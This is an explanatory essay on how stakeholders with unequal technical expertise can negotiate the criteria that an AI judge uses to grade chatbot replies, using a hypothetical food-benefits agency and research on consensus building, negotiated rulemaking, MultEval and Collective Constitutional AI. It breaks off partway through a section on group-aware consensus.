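# Consensus building for AI judge criteria when stakeholders have unequal expertise

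## What is an AI judge, and why would stakeholders write its criteria?

An AI judge is a language model that grades AI outputs against written criteria, either with a score or as pass or fail. Each criterion states what the judge should reward or penalise, such as "names the documents the applicant must send". A full set of criteria with its scoring rules is called a rubric. Developers use AI judges when they have more outputs than people can read and no simple program could check them, since advice and conversation rarely have one correct answer. Government testers use the method too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations measure what AI can do. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries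 and the European Union.

An AI judge's verdicts can affect people who had no part in building it, and some of them may want a say in its criteria. One way to give them a say is consensus building, a form of assisted negotiation that mediators developed for public disputes. The parties rework a proposal until nearly all of them can live with it. An AI judge complicates this process because usually only a few participants can test how it applies the criteria, even though everyone can read them.

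### How a judge reaches a verdict

Rubrics come from education, where they help different markers grade the same work in the same way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. The judge gives one overall grade with a holistic rubric, a separate score for each of several qualities with an analytic rubric, and only yes-or-no answers with an atomic rubric.

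With an atomic rubric, a program sends the model the output, the task that produced it and one criterion. The model answers that the output meets the criterion, fails it, or gives too little information to tell, and adds a sentence or two of explanation. The program then makes a new call for the next criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a toolkit for building such judges, keep the calls separate because a model that weighs several criteria at once tends to blur them together. Results in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) support this, as every model did worse, often by double digits, when one call contained four or five criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch call the explanations rationalisations after the fact, so a reader can use them to spot doubtful verdicts but not as a reliable record of how the model reached a verdict.

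Next the program combines the verdicts. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, has a simple rule for this. For that test 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 medical conversations, according to Chen and colleagues. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful behaviour, and *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives the formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total points of the criteria that the response meets}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

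Any result below 0 counts as 0. Suppose a food-benefits chatbot answers a question about renewing benefits, and an invented rubric has these four criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct renewal deadline | +8 | Yes |
| Names the documents to send | +5 | Yes |
| Explains how to appeal if the agency stops payment | +4 | No |
| Tells someone they are ineligible without asking about income | −9 | No |

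The reply earns 13 of 17 possible points, or 0.76. If the pass mark is 0.7, it passes even though it doesn't mention appeals. If the appeal criterion had carried 8 points, the same reply would have earned 13 of 21, or 0.62, and failed.

Developers can use these scores to block failing outputs, to rank systems by their average score across many outputs, or to train a model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A badly chosen criterion does more lasting damage in training, because it shapes what the model writes in future.

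An AI judge's score depends on more than its criteria. Someone also has to choose the model, the instructions on how strictly to interpret the criteria, any worked examples, the weights and the pass mark. Together with the criteria, these choices make up the evaluator, and changing any of them can change a verdict even when the criteria stay the same.

The choice of model seems to matter most in an AI judge's design. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, built judges from ten models, varied their instructions and rating scales, and found that the model was the main source of variation. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on a set of medical language models, reports grading one system on HealthBench with a different judge model from the one OpenAI had used. The system scored 6.9 points higher than with OpenAI's judge on the full test and 11.6 points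 higher on its hard portion, but 6.4 points lower on its Consensus portion. Because the gap changed direction, no fixed correction could convert one judge's scores into the other's.

Instructions can make a judge more or less lenient. In a task where judges marked answers right or wrong, Vaugrante and Hagendorff replaced a bare instruction with a detailed one that included examples. Wrong answers marked as right fell from 81.3% to 52.4% of the judges' mistakes, while overall accuracy hardly changed. In a separate task of rating how toxic a sentence was, changing only the rating scale could shift the average result by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Worked examples have mixed effects. When Rao and Callison-Burch gave a judge five of them before it marked students' chemistry answers, its agreement with human graders rose from 78.0% to 80.7%, with 54 of its 819 verdicts improving and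 32 getting worse.

AI judges can still be very accurate. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, judges that marked answers right or wrong were correct 96.5% of the time on average, though they were given the correct answers, which a judge of benefits advice often would not have. Their disagreements were concentrated in ambiguous cases, where two judges that differed only in their model disagreed 36.5% of the time, compared with about 4% across all items. Stakeholders are likely to disagree about ambiguous cases too, so agreeing on the wording of the criteria may leave much about the judge unsettled.

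### Criteria and interests

An AI judge can wrongly pass an output or wrongly reject one. Its criteria and pass marks set the balance between these mistakes, which often harm different people. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of hiring software, where one employer may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about screening out weak ones. In its guidance, the network treats this balance as a matter of business objectives, but good candidates whom the software rejects also have a stake in it.

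Public benefits show how far such interests can diverge. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps poorer households in the United States buy food, but Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs in social services* that its eligibility rules can be hard to understand. According to Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits*, a chatbot can give residents answers at any hour, on the bus or between jobs, and leave administrators with fewer repeat enquiries. But chatbots still get a lot wrong. The best model scored 76.93% in October 2026 on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a test of SNAP advice, so an agency has good reason to want replies checked before they go out.

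The two sides may disagree about what counts as a good reply. Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) explains that a recent federal law makes states pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits according to their payment error rate. The agency therefore has money at stake in whether claimants report their circumstances accurately, and might favour criteria that reward stern warnings about reporting. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), a small discrepancy, such as slightly different income figures on two aid applications, can push people out of programmes for which they qualify. Claimants' advocates might therefore want replies that explain how to correct a figure without scaring anyone off. The error rate covers households already in the programme, so it would not include a person who gives up after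 a discouraging reply.

People asked for criteria can produce conflicting ones. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people from 19 countries rated and wrote criteria for chatbot replies to contested questions. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another required Islamic context. The full collection holds about 15 criteria per question. To make a usable rubric, the researchers cut these to at most four highly rated and compatible ones, and they acknowledge that the shorter version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants. A cut that large leaves out some people's concerns, and the average ratings largely decided whose. Participants never saw the criteria that others had added, so they had no chance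 to look for wording that both sides could accept.

*MultEval* (Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) argues that criteria written by one person carry that person's assumptions and priorities into the judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation adds another bias by drawing evaluators towards qualities that a machine can score easily. For example, a renewal deadline is much easier to check than whether a reply treats a worried person with respect, so respect can drop out of a rubric without anyone having argued against it.

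Negotiation gives people a chance to notice such losses and bargain over them. Lawrence Susskind, a planning scholar and mediator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to develop consensus building as a method for public disputes, and *A Short Guide to Consensus Building* divides it into five steps. In convening, the body that starts the process (the convener) has a neutral outsider interview the stakeholders and map their disagreements, and the stakeholder groups then choose representatives. In clarifying responsibilities, the participants settle the facilitator's role, the agenda and the ground rules, which everyone signs. In deliberating, they gather facts together, invent options before committing to any, and revise a single shared draft. In deciding, they seek unanimity but settle for overwhelming agreement once they have made every effort to meet the remaining concerns.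 In implementing, they take the draft back to their groups, sign the result, and arrange to monitor it and reopen it if circumstances change. Whether people who dislike the result should accept it depends on conditions beyond these steps.

### Access and skill

A representative who bargains over criteria needs some idea of how the judge will apply them. Inspecting the judge to find this out takes both access and skill, and people can have either without the other. Access means being able to run the judge on outputs they choose and see the results, while skill means being able to design revealing tests and interpret the results.

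| | Has the skill to test | Lacks the skill to test |
|---|---|---|
| Can run the judge | A vendor's engineer rewords a criterion, reruns 500 replies and counts the changed verdicts | An agency manager with a login sees verdicts but cannot tell a fault from chance |
| Cannot run the judge | An outside statistician can design the test but has nothing to run it on | A claimant can read the criteria and has to take the rest on trust |

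A manager who can log in to an AI judge may still not know how the wording of a criterion will affect it, and this is easy to overlook because someone with access looks fully equipped. Chiang and colleagues gave four teaching specialists, all with doctorates, a private workspace in which to try out criteria on a set of chatbot replies. The specialists still found it hard to predict how a change of wording would affect the judge, and one suspected that small changes made no difference. They had only half an hour with the system, so practice might have helped.

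Whole institutions can also have access to a system but lack the skill to assess it. Arkansas used an algorithm, though not an AI judge, to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and thousands of residents lost hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios that it had made no projections of how large the cuts would be and lacked staff with the necessary expertise. An agency can give a representative access in an afternoon by issuing a login, but to assess the system the representative also needs training or an expert they have reason to trust.

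### A benefits agency and twenty representatives

A hypothetical benefits agency has a chatbot that answers questions about food assistance. Staff currently read every reply before it goes out, so claimants have to wait. The agency wants an AI judge to decide which replies can skip this review. Replies that reach the pass mark would go straight to the claimant, and the rest would wait for staff.

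The agency convenes twenty representatives to write the criteria. Five come from the agency and the vendor that supplies the judge, and they can run the judge on any reply they like. The other fifteen see only the text of the criteria. Two of them represent claimants, and thirteen represent caseworkers, county offices, charities and other groups. One or two of the thirteen may know a fair amount about testing software, but they can't test the judge without access to it.

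Both kinds of mistake harm claimants. If the judge passes a reply with the wrong deadline, a family may lose a month of food assistance, and if it holds back a sound reply, someone waits days for an answer they could have had immediately. Suppose the group is considering the criterion "does not discourage an eligible person from applying". All twenty members can argue about the wording. The vendor's representative can also test the criterion by giving the judge a reply that opens with "Most students do not qualify" and seeing whether it passes, while the two people who speak for claimants would have to ask someone to run that test for them.

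## What makes a consensus-building process legitimate?

A process is legitimate if people have good reason to accept its result, including people who dislike it. A group may accept a decision without good reason, because nobody explained how it would affect them, or reject one that others reached fairly. With AI judges, people can easily accept a result they shouldn't, since someone who can't test a judge may be content with criteria that will serve them badly.

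Most of the advice on earning acceptance comes from people who mediate public disputes or study mediation. *A Short Guide to Consensus Building* sets out a procedure, and *Deliberative Democracy and Dispute Resolution* (Susskind, 2009) defends the approach as an improvement on majority voting. *Consensus Building* (Innes, 2004) answers critics and lists eight conditions a process must meet to count as consensus building. All three works focus on making the process succeed and don't offer a theory of legitimacy, but seven of the conditions they describe would also give someone who dislikes the result a reason to accept it.

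### Seven conditions

1. Everyone with a stake takes part, through representatives whom their own groups chose. People have little reason to honour a promise from a spokesperson they would never have picked. If several people claim to speak for one group, the Guide has the group's members meet with a facilitator and choose by acclaim or by a large majority, such as 65%. If a group can't organise at all, the other participants can agree on a proxy. Innes wants a full range of stakeholders but is less strict about who picks the representatives, and accepts advocacy groups that speak for people on the margins.

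2. All participants are equally able to take part. If someone stays quiet because they couldn't follow a proposal, the others can't treat that as consent. Innes makes equal ability a condition of the process. Susskind asks for something easier to deliver, which is a neutral who helps any group that needs it to prepare.

3. Participants share what they know, and outsiders can see how the group works. A party that learns a crucial fact only after signing has good grounds to withdraw. Innes is concerned with information inside the room, which should be accessible and fully shared. The Guide pays more attention to people outside, who should in due course be able to see the group's mandate, members, proposals, decision rules and finances. It lets a group keep some matters confidential if the ground rules explain why.

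4. Participants set the ground rules. A convener who controls the agenda can settle a good deal before anyone speaks, so Innes wants conveners to impose no limits on time or content. Susskind accepts a tight timetable and lets an elected body approve limits at the outset, since officials will have to act on the result. Suppose an agency invites people to write a judge's criteria but refuses to discuss its pass mark. That breaks Innes's condition, while Susskind's might allow it if everyone accepted the limit before they started.

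5. Anyone can withhold agreement. A yes is only informative if the person could have said no. According to the Guide, nobody should have to give up their interests for the sake of harmony, and Innes adds that exit is always an option. How much that option is worth depends on what a party can expect if the talks fail. Negotiators call the best such prospect a BATNA, short for best alternative to a negotiated agreement.

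6. The group makes a real effort to satisfy holdouts, the few who cannot live with a proposal that nearly everyone else accepts. In the Guide's procedure, the group asks each holdout to suggest a change that would make the package acceptable to them without making it less attractive to anyone who already supports it. That way the majority finds out whether it could have met the objection cheaply.

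7. Constituents review the draft, and the agreement provides for monitoring and a way to reopen it. Representatives who spend months together can drift away from the people who sent them. Innes warns that some are so pleased to be part of the discussion that they stop holding out for their group, and recommends regular check-ins. Monitoring and reopening come from the Guide. They are not among Innes's eight conditions, though Innes does expect later rounds of talks to deal with implementation.

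Innes also requires a task that matters to the participants, and bargaining that starts from their underlying interests instead of fixed demands. Both probably help a group reach a good agreement, but they have less to do with legitimacy, because a group can bargain clumsily and still treat its members fairly.

### How much agreement is enough?

Consensus in this tradition means overwhelming agreement, not unanimity. The Guide gives no exact threshold, but describes a claim of consensus as "very hard to make" with fewer than 90% of participants in agreement. Unanimity isn't required because giving every member a veto invites blackmail. One member could demand something unrelated to the dispute in exchange for signing.

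Innes puts the usual target lower, at 80–90%, but adds that the agreement should include stakeholders from all the major interests. This condition can matter more than the percentage. In the benefits agency's group of twenty, a proposal could reach the Guide's minimum with eighteen members (90%) in favour and both of the claimants' representatives opposed. It would fail under Innes's rule because claimants are a major interest.

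A United States federal agency normally drafts a rule, publishes it and invites comments. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, it can first set up a committee of groups the rule would affect, such as companies and citizen organizations, to negotiate a draft with its staff. The agency typically adopts whatever the committee agrees on as its proposed rule, then takes comments as usual (Coglianese, 1997, *Assessing Consensus*).

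The Negotiated Rulemaking Act defines consensus as "unanimous concurrence among the interests represented" on the committee, unless the committee agrees on a looser definition. An "interest" is a group of parties who have a similar point of view or are likely to be affected by the rule in a similar way. By default, any interest, such as claimants, could therefore block a proposal no matter how many seats it had.

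Regulatory negotiation committees have chosen different definitions of consensus. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reports interviews with former committee members, 52% of whom said consensus had meant unanimity in their negotiation, while 36% described something looser, such as a result that people could live with. Even under a strict rule, members could often avoid voting on each issue and judge only the final package, so a representative could object to one part for the record without blocking the whole agreement.

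The Act is weaker than Susskind's method on the choice of representatives. Groups may volunteer, but the agency decides who sits on the committee. Under the Code, the agency must consider whether it can assemble a balanced committee of people who "can adequately represent" the interests at stake, and whether it has the resources to support the committee, including technical assistance, and is willing to commit them. Freeman and Langbein found that 12% of participants had to press the agency for a seat.

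### Four tests of the result

A fair process can still produce a poor agreement. Susskind therefore judges the outcome as well, with four tests that different people apply.

| Test | Who or what decides | The question |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The parties | Do the people who negotiated the agreement think it fair? |
| Efficiency | An independent analyst | Did the parties miss a deal that would have helped some of them and hurt none? |
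| Stability | The terms of the agreement | Does the agreement last, by the standard its own terms set? |
| Wisdom | The parties and independent analysts, looking back | Does it still seem a good decision, given what people know now? |

Efficiency is the least obvious of these. In the benefits example, a criterion that rewards stern warnings about reporting income serves only the agency, while one that rewards telling people exactly what to report and how to correct a mistake might serve both the agency and claimants. If the group chose the first criterion when the second was available, an analyst would call the agreement inefficient even if everyone had signed it.

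The test of fairness has a different weakness when expertise is unequal. The parties apply it themselves, and a party can sincerely call an agreement fair because it doesn't understand what the agreement will do. The test of wisdom may catch the error, but only after people have lived with the result. Claimants who weren't in the room can apply the four tests only through their representatives. The list itself is also open to debate, and slides from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Negotiation and Dispute Resolution in the Public Sector* (2021) present the same four tests with a question for students about whether there should be others instead.

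### What happened to negotiated rules

Negotiated rulemaking has an unusually measurable but small record. Coglianese searched federal records and found that agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings by the end of 1996 and completed 35, less than 0.1% of all the final rules they issued from 1983 onwards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed 12 of the 35 and used the method more than any other agency.

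Supporters of negotiated rulemaking had promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. The twelve negotiated EPA rules took 1,013 days on average, compared with 1,108 for a broader set of substantial EPA rules in an earlier study, but the difference disappeared when Coglianese included three unfinished negotiations. Opponents challenged six of the twelve rules, or 50%, in court. According to court dockets, the rate was 26% for all EPA rules from 1987 to 1991, and 35% for significant rules under two major statutes from 1980 to 1991. Officials and scholars had long repeated a much higher figure of about 80% for all EPA rules, which would have made 50% an improvement, but Coglianese traced it to speeches by an EPA administrator and found no analysis behind it.

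The 35% figure is the better comparison, since agencies didn't negotiate over trivial rules. But twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation provokes lawsuits. If the true rate for negotiated rules were also 35%, six or more of the twelve would be challenged by chance about one time in five. The numbers do undermine the promise that negotiation would largely end litigation. Coglianese draws a stronger conclusion, that formal negotiation can ["actually expand the range of potential conflicts"], and the individual cases lend this some support.

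Some of the lawsuits came from people who had no seat. When the EPA negotiated standards for cleaner petrol, the committee included environmental groups and the car, oil and renewable fuel industries, but nobody representing the firms that haul fuel by road. The final rule made those firms liable if the fuel they carried fell short of the standards. Their trade association sued, and the EPA agreed to revise the rule. But a seat didn't guarantee acceptance. Oil companies also sued, and so did their trade association, which had been on the committee.

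Philip Harter, a leading early advocate of negotiated rulemaking, disputed the figures. As Freeman and Langbein recount, Harter argued that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and counted an abandoned negotiation as complete, and that negotiated rulemaking cut the time by about 32%. Harter also said that none of the rules challenged in court matched what the committee had agreed. If so, the agency's follow-through was at fault and the negotiation itself may have been sound. Coglianese had already cited suits by outsiders against rules that the participants found acceptable, and later replied to Harter at length in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001).

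A lawsuit is a crude sign of illegitimacy because, as Coglianese acknowledges, one can follow a process that was neither a failure nor especially contentious. Innes objects that studies of this kind pay too much attention to speed and to whether people reached agreement, when the lasting gains may be shared understanding and working relationships.

### What participants thought

The best evidence on acceptance comes from a study by Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein, which Freeman and Langbein summarise. The researchers first interviewed about 100 participants from eight negotiated EPA rulemakings by telephone. They then asked the same questions of participants in six conventional rulemakings, matched to the negotiated ones on factors such as subject, complexity and depth of disagreement. The researchers compared the two sets of answers, so no participant had to say which method they preferred.

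Among participants in negotiated rulemaking, 79% rated the process positively overall, and the average rating was 2.1 on a scale from −5 to +5. When asked what they liked, 43% named something they had learned, most often from other participants. Freeman and Langbein report that participants in negotiated rulemaking were more satisfied than those in conventional rulemaking, regardless of what kind of organisation they came from or how much the rule benefited it. Freeman and Langbein call this difference in satisfaction a "legitimacy benefit".

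The size of the reported benefit depends on the question asked. In a draft of the second phase that Coglianese saw, 85% of participants in negotiated rulemaking said that the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, compared with 76% in conventional rulemaking, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample may also make negotiation look better than it is. Coglianese points out that only six of the 101 people interviewed came from a negotiation that had failed to reach consensus. The researchers had also dropped a bitter dispute over protecting farmworkers from pesticides because they had trouble locating the people involved.

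Freeman and Langbein define legitimacy as how acceptable a rule is to those who helped develop it. They consider that people may rate a process highly because they put so much work into it, but argue that this wouldn't reduce the benefit. That is correct on their definition. But if legitimacy means having good reason to accept a result, it matters why people approve, and hard work on an agreement isn't a reason to think it a good one. The study also can't show whether people outside the committees accepted the rules.

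Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford surveyed several hundred case studies of dispute resolution and, by Susskind's account, found that many of the efforts did not lead to enthusiastic implementation by large numbers of stakeholders who had not been at the table. Susskind is not surprised because, he says, in many of these cases nobody had made sure that the groups chose their own representatives, gave them a clear mandate after some joint fact-finding, and reviewed the draft before it became final.

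This reply is fair, but if every failure can be blamed on a missing condition, no failure can count against the method. Innes similarly withholds the name consensus building from processes that don't meet the eight conditions. The reply would be more convincing with a comparison of results between cases that met the conditions and cases that didn't, but Susskind gives no such figures. Innes does study cases close to the ideal, and reports joint learning, new ideas and partnerships that outlast the talks. But choosing cases that way makes it hard to tell which conditions produced these results, or whether the disputes were easier to begin with. The seven conditions are best read as experienced practitioners' advice with a sensible reason behind each, and nobody has yet shown that all seven are necessary.

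### Can a good process equalise power?

Critics have long suspected that negotiation favours whoever has the most money and expertise. In a 1996 court opinion, Judge Richard Posner suggested that negotiated rulemaking might be the "final confirmation" of the theory that industries capture their regulators. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell shares that suspicion but notes recent evidence that firms have captured ordinary rulemaking too, so the only choice may be between two forms of capture.

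Innes answers the critics by distinguishing power around the table from power outside the room. Innes argues that power around the table "can largely be equalized" by managing the discussion skilfully, sharing information and educating the participants. Power outside the room stays as it was, and everyone at the table knows who has it. Innes adds that the strong can't simply ignore the weak, since a party able to get what it wants alone wouldn't have come.

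The EPA interviews offer a rough test of whether negotiation levels the table. Freeman and Langbein give these figures for the negotiated rules.

| | Environmental groups | Business | EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers saying they had all the information they needed | 0% | 70% | 36% |
| Answers saying they needed scientific or technical information | 64% | about 25% | 0% |
| Participants who thought they had little or no influence on the rule | 41% | 8% | 18% |

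The bottom figure for business excludes small firms, 33% of which reported little or no influence. Large companies spent an average of $432,000 on research and gathering information, compared with $2,260 for state governments, but differences in spending were not statistically significant in this small sample.

Participants in these talks were not on an equal footing, but that doesn't quite refute Innes, whose claim is about what a well-run process can achieve. Of the reasons participants gave for lacking information, 31% were that someone else had it and didn't share it, so the talks fell short of Innes's own condition. Sharing would not have solved everything, because some participants also lacked the skill to use the information. Several said they had struggled to absorb the volume and complexity of the technical material even when others presented it to them.

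Freeman and Langbein doubt that negotiation made the inequality worse. They found the same gap in perceived influence in conventional rulemaking, and participants who complained of undue influence variously blamed business, the EPA and environmental groups. But when Langbein (2002) compared the two methods at the EPA in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, negotiated rulemaking appeared more responsive to participants, yet its outcomes "may be more unequal" than those of conventional rulemaking. The two findings are compatible if all participants gain something from negotiation and better-resourced participants gain more.

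Innes's claim about power outside the room is more convincing, and it weakens the claim about power inside. A party with money can hire experts before the talks begin, and those experts shape what it can say during them. Innes in effect concedes this by recommending that poorer groups get resources to hire their own experts beforehand, and by adding that weaker parties often need lawsuits or social movements for leverage. Susskind is more sceptical of litigation, which wealthier opponents can drag out, but agrees that leverage matters. According to *environmental justice* (2009), a post on the blog The Consensus Building Approach, an organised community with independently gathered evidence can compel a company to negotiate.

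Some strong parties also take part without needing the others' agreement. An agency that could write its AI judge's criteria alone may still invite claimants because their signatures would make the judge easier to defend. A good facilitator can make sure that the two claimants' representatives speak as often as the vendor's engineer and get answers to their questions. But the facilitator can't give them the engineer's test results or the training to check those results, so somebody has to arrange and pay for that help before the bargaining begins.

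## Who writes judge criteria today, and is a seat at the table enough?

Most tools for building AI judges are designed for one person to write the criteria. To learn what happens when several people write them, Chiang and colleagues interviewed ten people who had worked in teams that evaluate language models. Six were experts in a subject such as teaching, two were developers, and two were both.

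In these teams, developers tended to build the system and call in the experts once it worked reasonably well. The experts explained what a good output should contain, and the developers turned their explanations into criteria, which could lose some of the meaning. In one team's "show-and-tell" method, an expert corrected a bad chatbot reply and gave both versions to a developer, who had to work out what the expert had objected to, often without hearing the reasons.

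Developers or project leads usually decided which of the experts' requirements to use, and one interviewee recalled a team that "just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do". This can be sensible, because a criterion that the judge can't apply reliably may do more harm than good. But whoever drops a criterion for technical reasons also drops the concern behind it, and may be the only one who can tell whether those reasons were sound.

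Ten interviews can't show how common these habits are, especially because five of the ten people came from a single project on a teaching chatbot. The researchers also recruited only people with experience of evaluating outputs in a team, which excluded anyone who is affected by a judge's verdicts but has never worked on one, such as a benefits claimant.

### A tool for arguing about criteria

After the interviews, Chiang and colleagues built MultEval, a web tool in which several people can propose and test criteria for the same judge. They based it on a theory of group agreement that Briggs and two colleagues published in 2005, not on Susskind's work. In Briggs's theory, a group reaches agreement through a cycle in which someone makes a proposal, the others say whether they could commit to it, the group works out why anyone objects, and someone revises the proposal. Objections can have five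 causes, which would look something like this in the benefits agency's group.

| Cause of disagreement | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Does "discourage" cover a true statement that most students do not qualify? |
| Mental model | One member expects the judge to pass a reply that gives the rule and then the exceptions, and another expects it to fail |
| Information | The vendor has seen test results that the claimants' representatives have not |
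| Goals | The agency wants fewer payment errors, and claimants want fewer eligible people to give up |
| Taste | Everyone wants helpful replies, but some put warmth first and others brevity |

Unequal expertise mostly causes disagreements about mental models and information. A group that doesn't recognise these could spend an afternoon bargaining over something that a test would settle in minutes. The opposite mistake, treating a conflict of goals as a misunderstanding, is probably worse for claimants. If the vendor's engineer makes it, the claimants' representatives may get an explanation when they wanted a concession.

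MultEval uses a language model to suggest which kind of disagreement lies behind a proposal. To check its suggestions, two of the researchers labelled 40 invented proposals for a mental health chatbot. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before the two researchers discussed their labels, their agreement was 0.48 for meaning and 0.41 for goals, but only 0.07 for mental models and 0.05 for information. The language model's best scores against the labels they eventually settled on were for information (0.605) and mental models (0.540), and its worst was for meaning (0.225). Chiang and colleagues say that the model and the people did poorly on the same categories, but these figures show nearly the opposite, since the model scored best on the two categories where the researchers had agreed least. The researchers' low initial agreement does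 suggest that people reading a proposal find it hard to tell when someone's objection comes from a lack of information.

Each member of a MultEval team has a private sandbox for rewriting a criterion and seeing which of the judge's verdicts change. When members propose a change, they can attach the affected replies so that others see its effects as well as its wording. The other members then vote and comment, and an administrator accepts or rejects the proposal. The software also shows members a varied selection of replies first, which should bring out disagreements sooner than near-identical replies would.

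In MultEval, an administrator can ignore the votes, so a team could follow the whole cycle and still have one person decide. Susskind's method has no such role. It also covers questions the cycle leaves open, including who belongs in the group, who chose them, and what the majority owes to holdouts.

### Four specialists and an administrator

Chiang and colleagues tried MultEval with the four teaching specialists mentioned earlier, who had trouble with wording. All four worked at the University of Notre Dame and had evaluated teaching chatbots together before. In a 90-minute video call, they wrote criteria for judging 26 chatbot replies to teachers' questions. Each first drafted alone for ten minutes. The group then used the tool for half an hour, starting by pooling their drafts and agreeing on a common vocabulary. One specialist thought the group had ended up with seven criteria, and that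 a person working alone would have had two or three.

The group didn't want an administrator at first because, as one member put it, "we're all equal". Soon after starting work, they changed their minds and chose a colleague who seemed organised and sure of the task. The new administrator approved the early proposals as they came in, since the group had already removed the duplicates. The interview afterwards revealed that the four had different ideas of the job. Some thought the administrator would decide which criteria went into the final set, as the software allowed, but the administrator thought the role was purely logistical.

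This did no harm, because the specialists hardly disagreed about anything. If a criterion had been contested, they would have discovered mid-argument that they had never agreed who could end it. *A Short Guide to Consensus Building* avoids this by having the group write down the facilitator's responsibilities before it deliberates. The way the four chose their administrator would also be risky in a less equal group. One specialist had turned the job down for fear of not fully understanding the task, so it went to someone more confident. In the benefits agency's group, the most confident candidate would probably be the vendor's engineer.

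Chiang and colleagues describe the specialists' trouble with wording as a lack of "behavioral legibility". A judge is legible if people can predict how a change to the criteria will change its verdicts. For example, a member might correctly expect that replacing "does not discourage" with "actively encourages" would make many more replies fail. The specialists couldn't make such predictions, and the researchers think this held back the discussion as well as the drafting, because people hesitated to insist on a change when they couldn't tell what it would do. The group dropped one small dispute, about how to name the criteria, because they assumed, without testing it, that names would barely affect the result.

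If the researchers are right, an AI judge that people can't understand can make a group look more united than it is. A representative who can't tell whether a rewording matters has little reason to fight over it, and the others may mistake their silence for agreement. Personal experience can help somewhat. One specialist said they would have argued harder for a criterion based on something they had been through. Claimants have plenty of relevant experience, such as receiving a letter that made them give up an application. Although they would know exactly what they wanted from a criterion, they still couldn't tell whether its wording would achieve that.

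The evidence for this effect is one short session and the researchers' interpretation of what four people said about it. Chiang and colleagues call the session a best-case scenario because the four shared a profession and much of their outlook, and they expect more tension in mixed teams. Their expectation seems right for conflicts of value but is less obvious for legibility, since a mixed team might include a software tester who could explain the judge to the rest. All four specialists also had the same access to the judge, so the session can't show what happens when only some members can run it.

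### Asking more people

Other projects have collected criteria from hundreds of people. They differ in whom they asked, who turned the answers into a final text, and who had final authority over that text.

Only physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, though *ClinAlign* (2026) notes that patients and other lay people appear in the test's conversations. The 262 physicians came from 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI chose a single model, GPT-4.1, as the judge and checked afterwards how well it agreed with physicians, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). The part of the test called Consensus contains only the most thoroughly validated criteria, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* explains, and its name does not refer to negotiation.

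There are good reasons to have experts write medical criteria. A patient can't be expected to know a safe dose, and Chen and colleagues report that judges became about 27% more accurate when expert-written criteria replaced ones written by a model. ClinAlign also found that a model trained with rubrics doctors had revised scored higher on six of seven measures than one trained with the automatic drafts. But accuracy in these comparisons largely means agreement with expert judgement, so they don't show whether patients would have asked for something else.

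HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional, is even more firmly a test by and for professionals. OpenAI released it in April 2026 alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free tool for medical staff (Becker's Physician Leadership, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). The test has 525 cases, each with a rubric that physicians developed for a clinician's question (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Leaving lay people out is easier to defend here because the physicians are writing criteria for a tool for their peers, though patients can still be harmed by bad advice to their doctors. The case for leaving lay people out is weaker in ClinConsensus, a Chinese test in which physicians curated all 75,000 criteria although about 40% of the cases fall outside its professional-facing category.

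Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project took the opposite approach in an experiment in which about a thousand members of the American public supplied principles for training a chatbot (Huang, Siddarth et al., *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). In Anthropic's training method, a model compares possible replies against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and the replies it chooses shape how the chatbot behaves. The constitution therefore serves much the same purpose as an AI judge's criteria.

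The 1,002 participants matched the US adult population on age, gender, income and geography. They used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's, and produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything off topic, which left 275 statements. They reworded some they would otherwise have had to delete. They also removed demands that a constitution couldn't meet, such as that the AI report illegal activity. This resembles the filtering that Chiang and colleagues heard about in their interviews, but these researchers set their rules in advance and published them.

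To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and found two. For each statement *s*, it estimated how likely a random member of each group *g* was to agree, and multiplied the results:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

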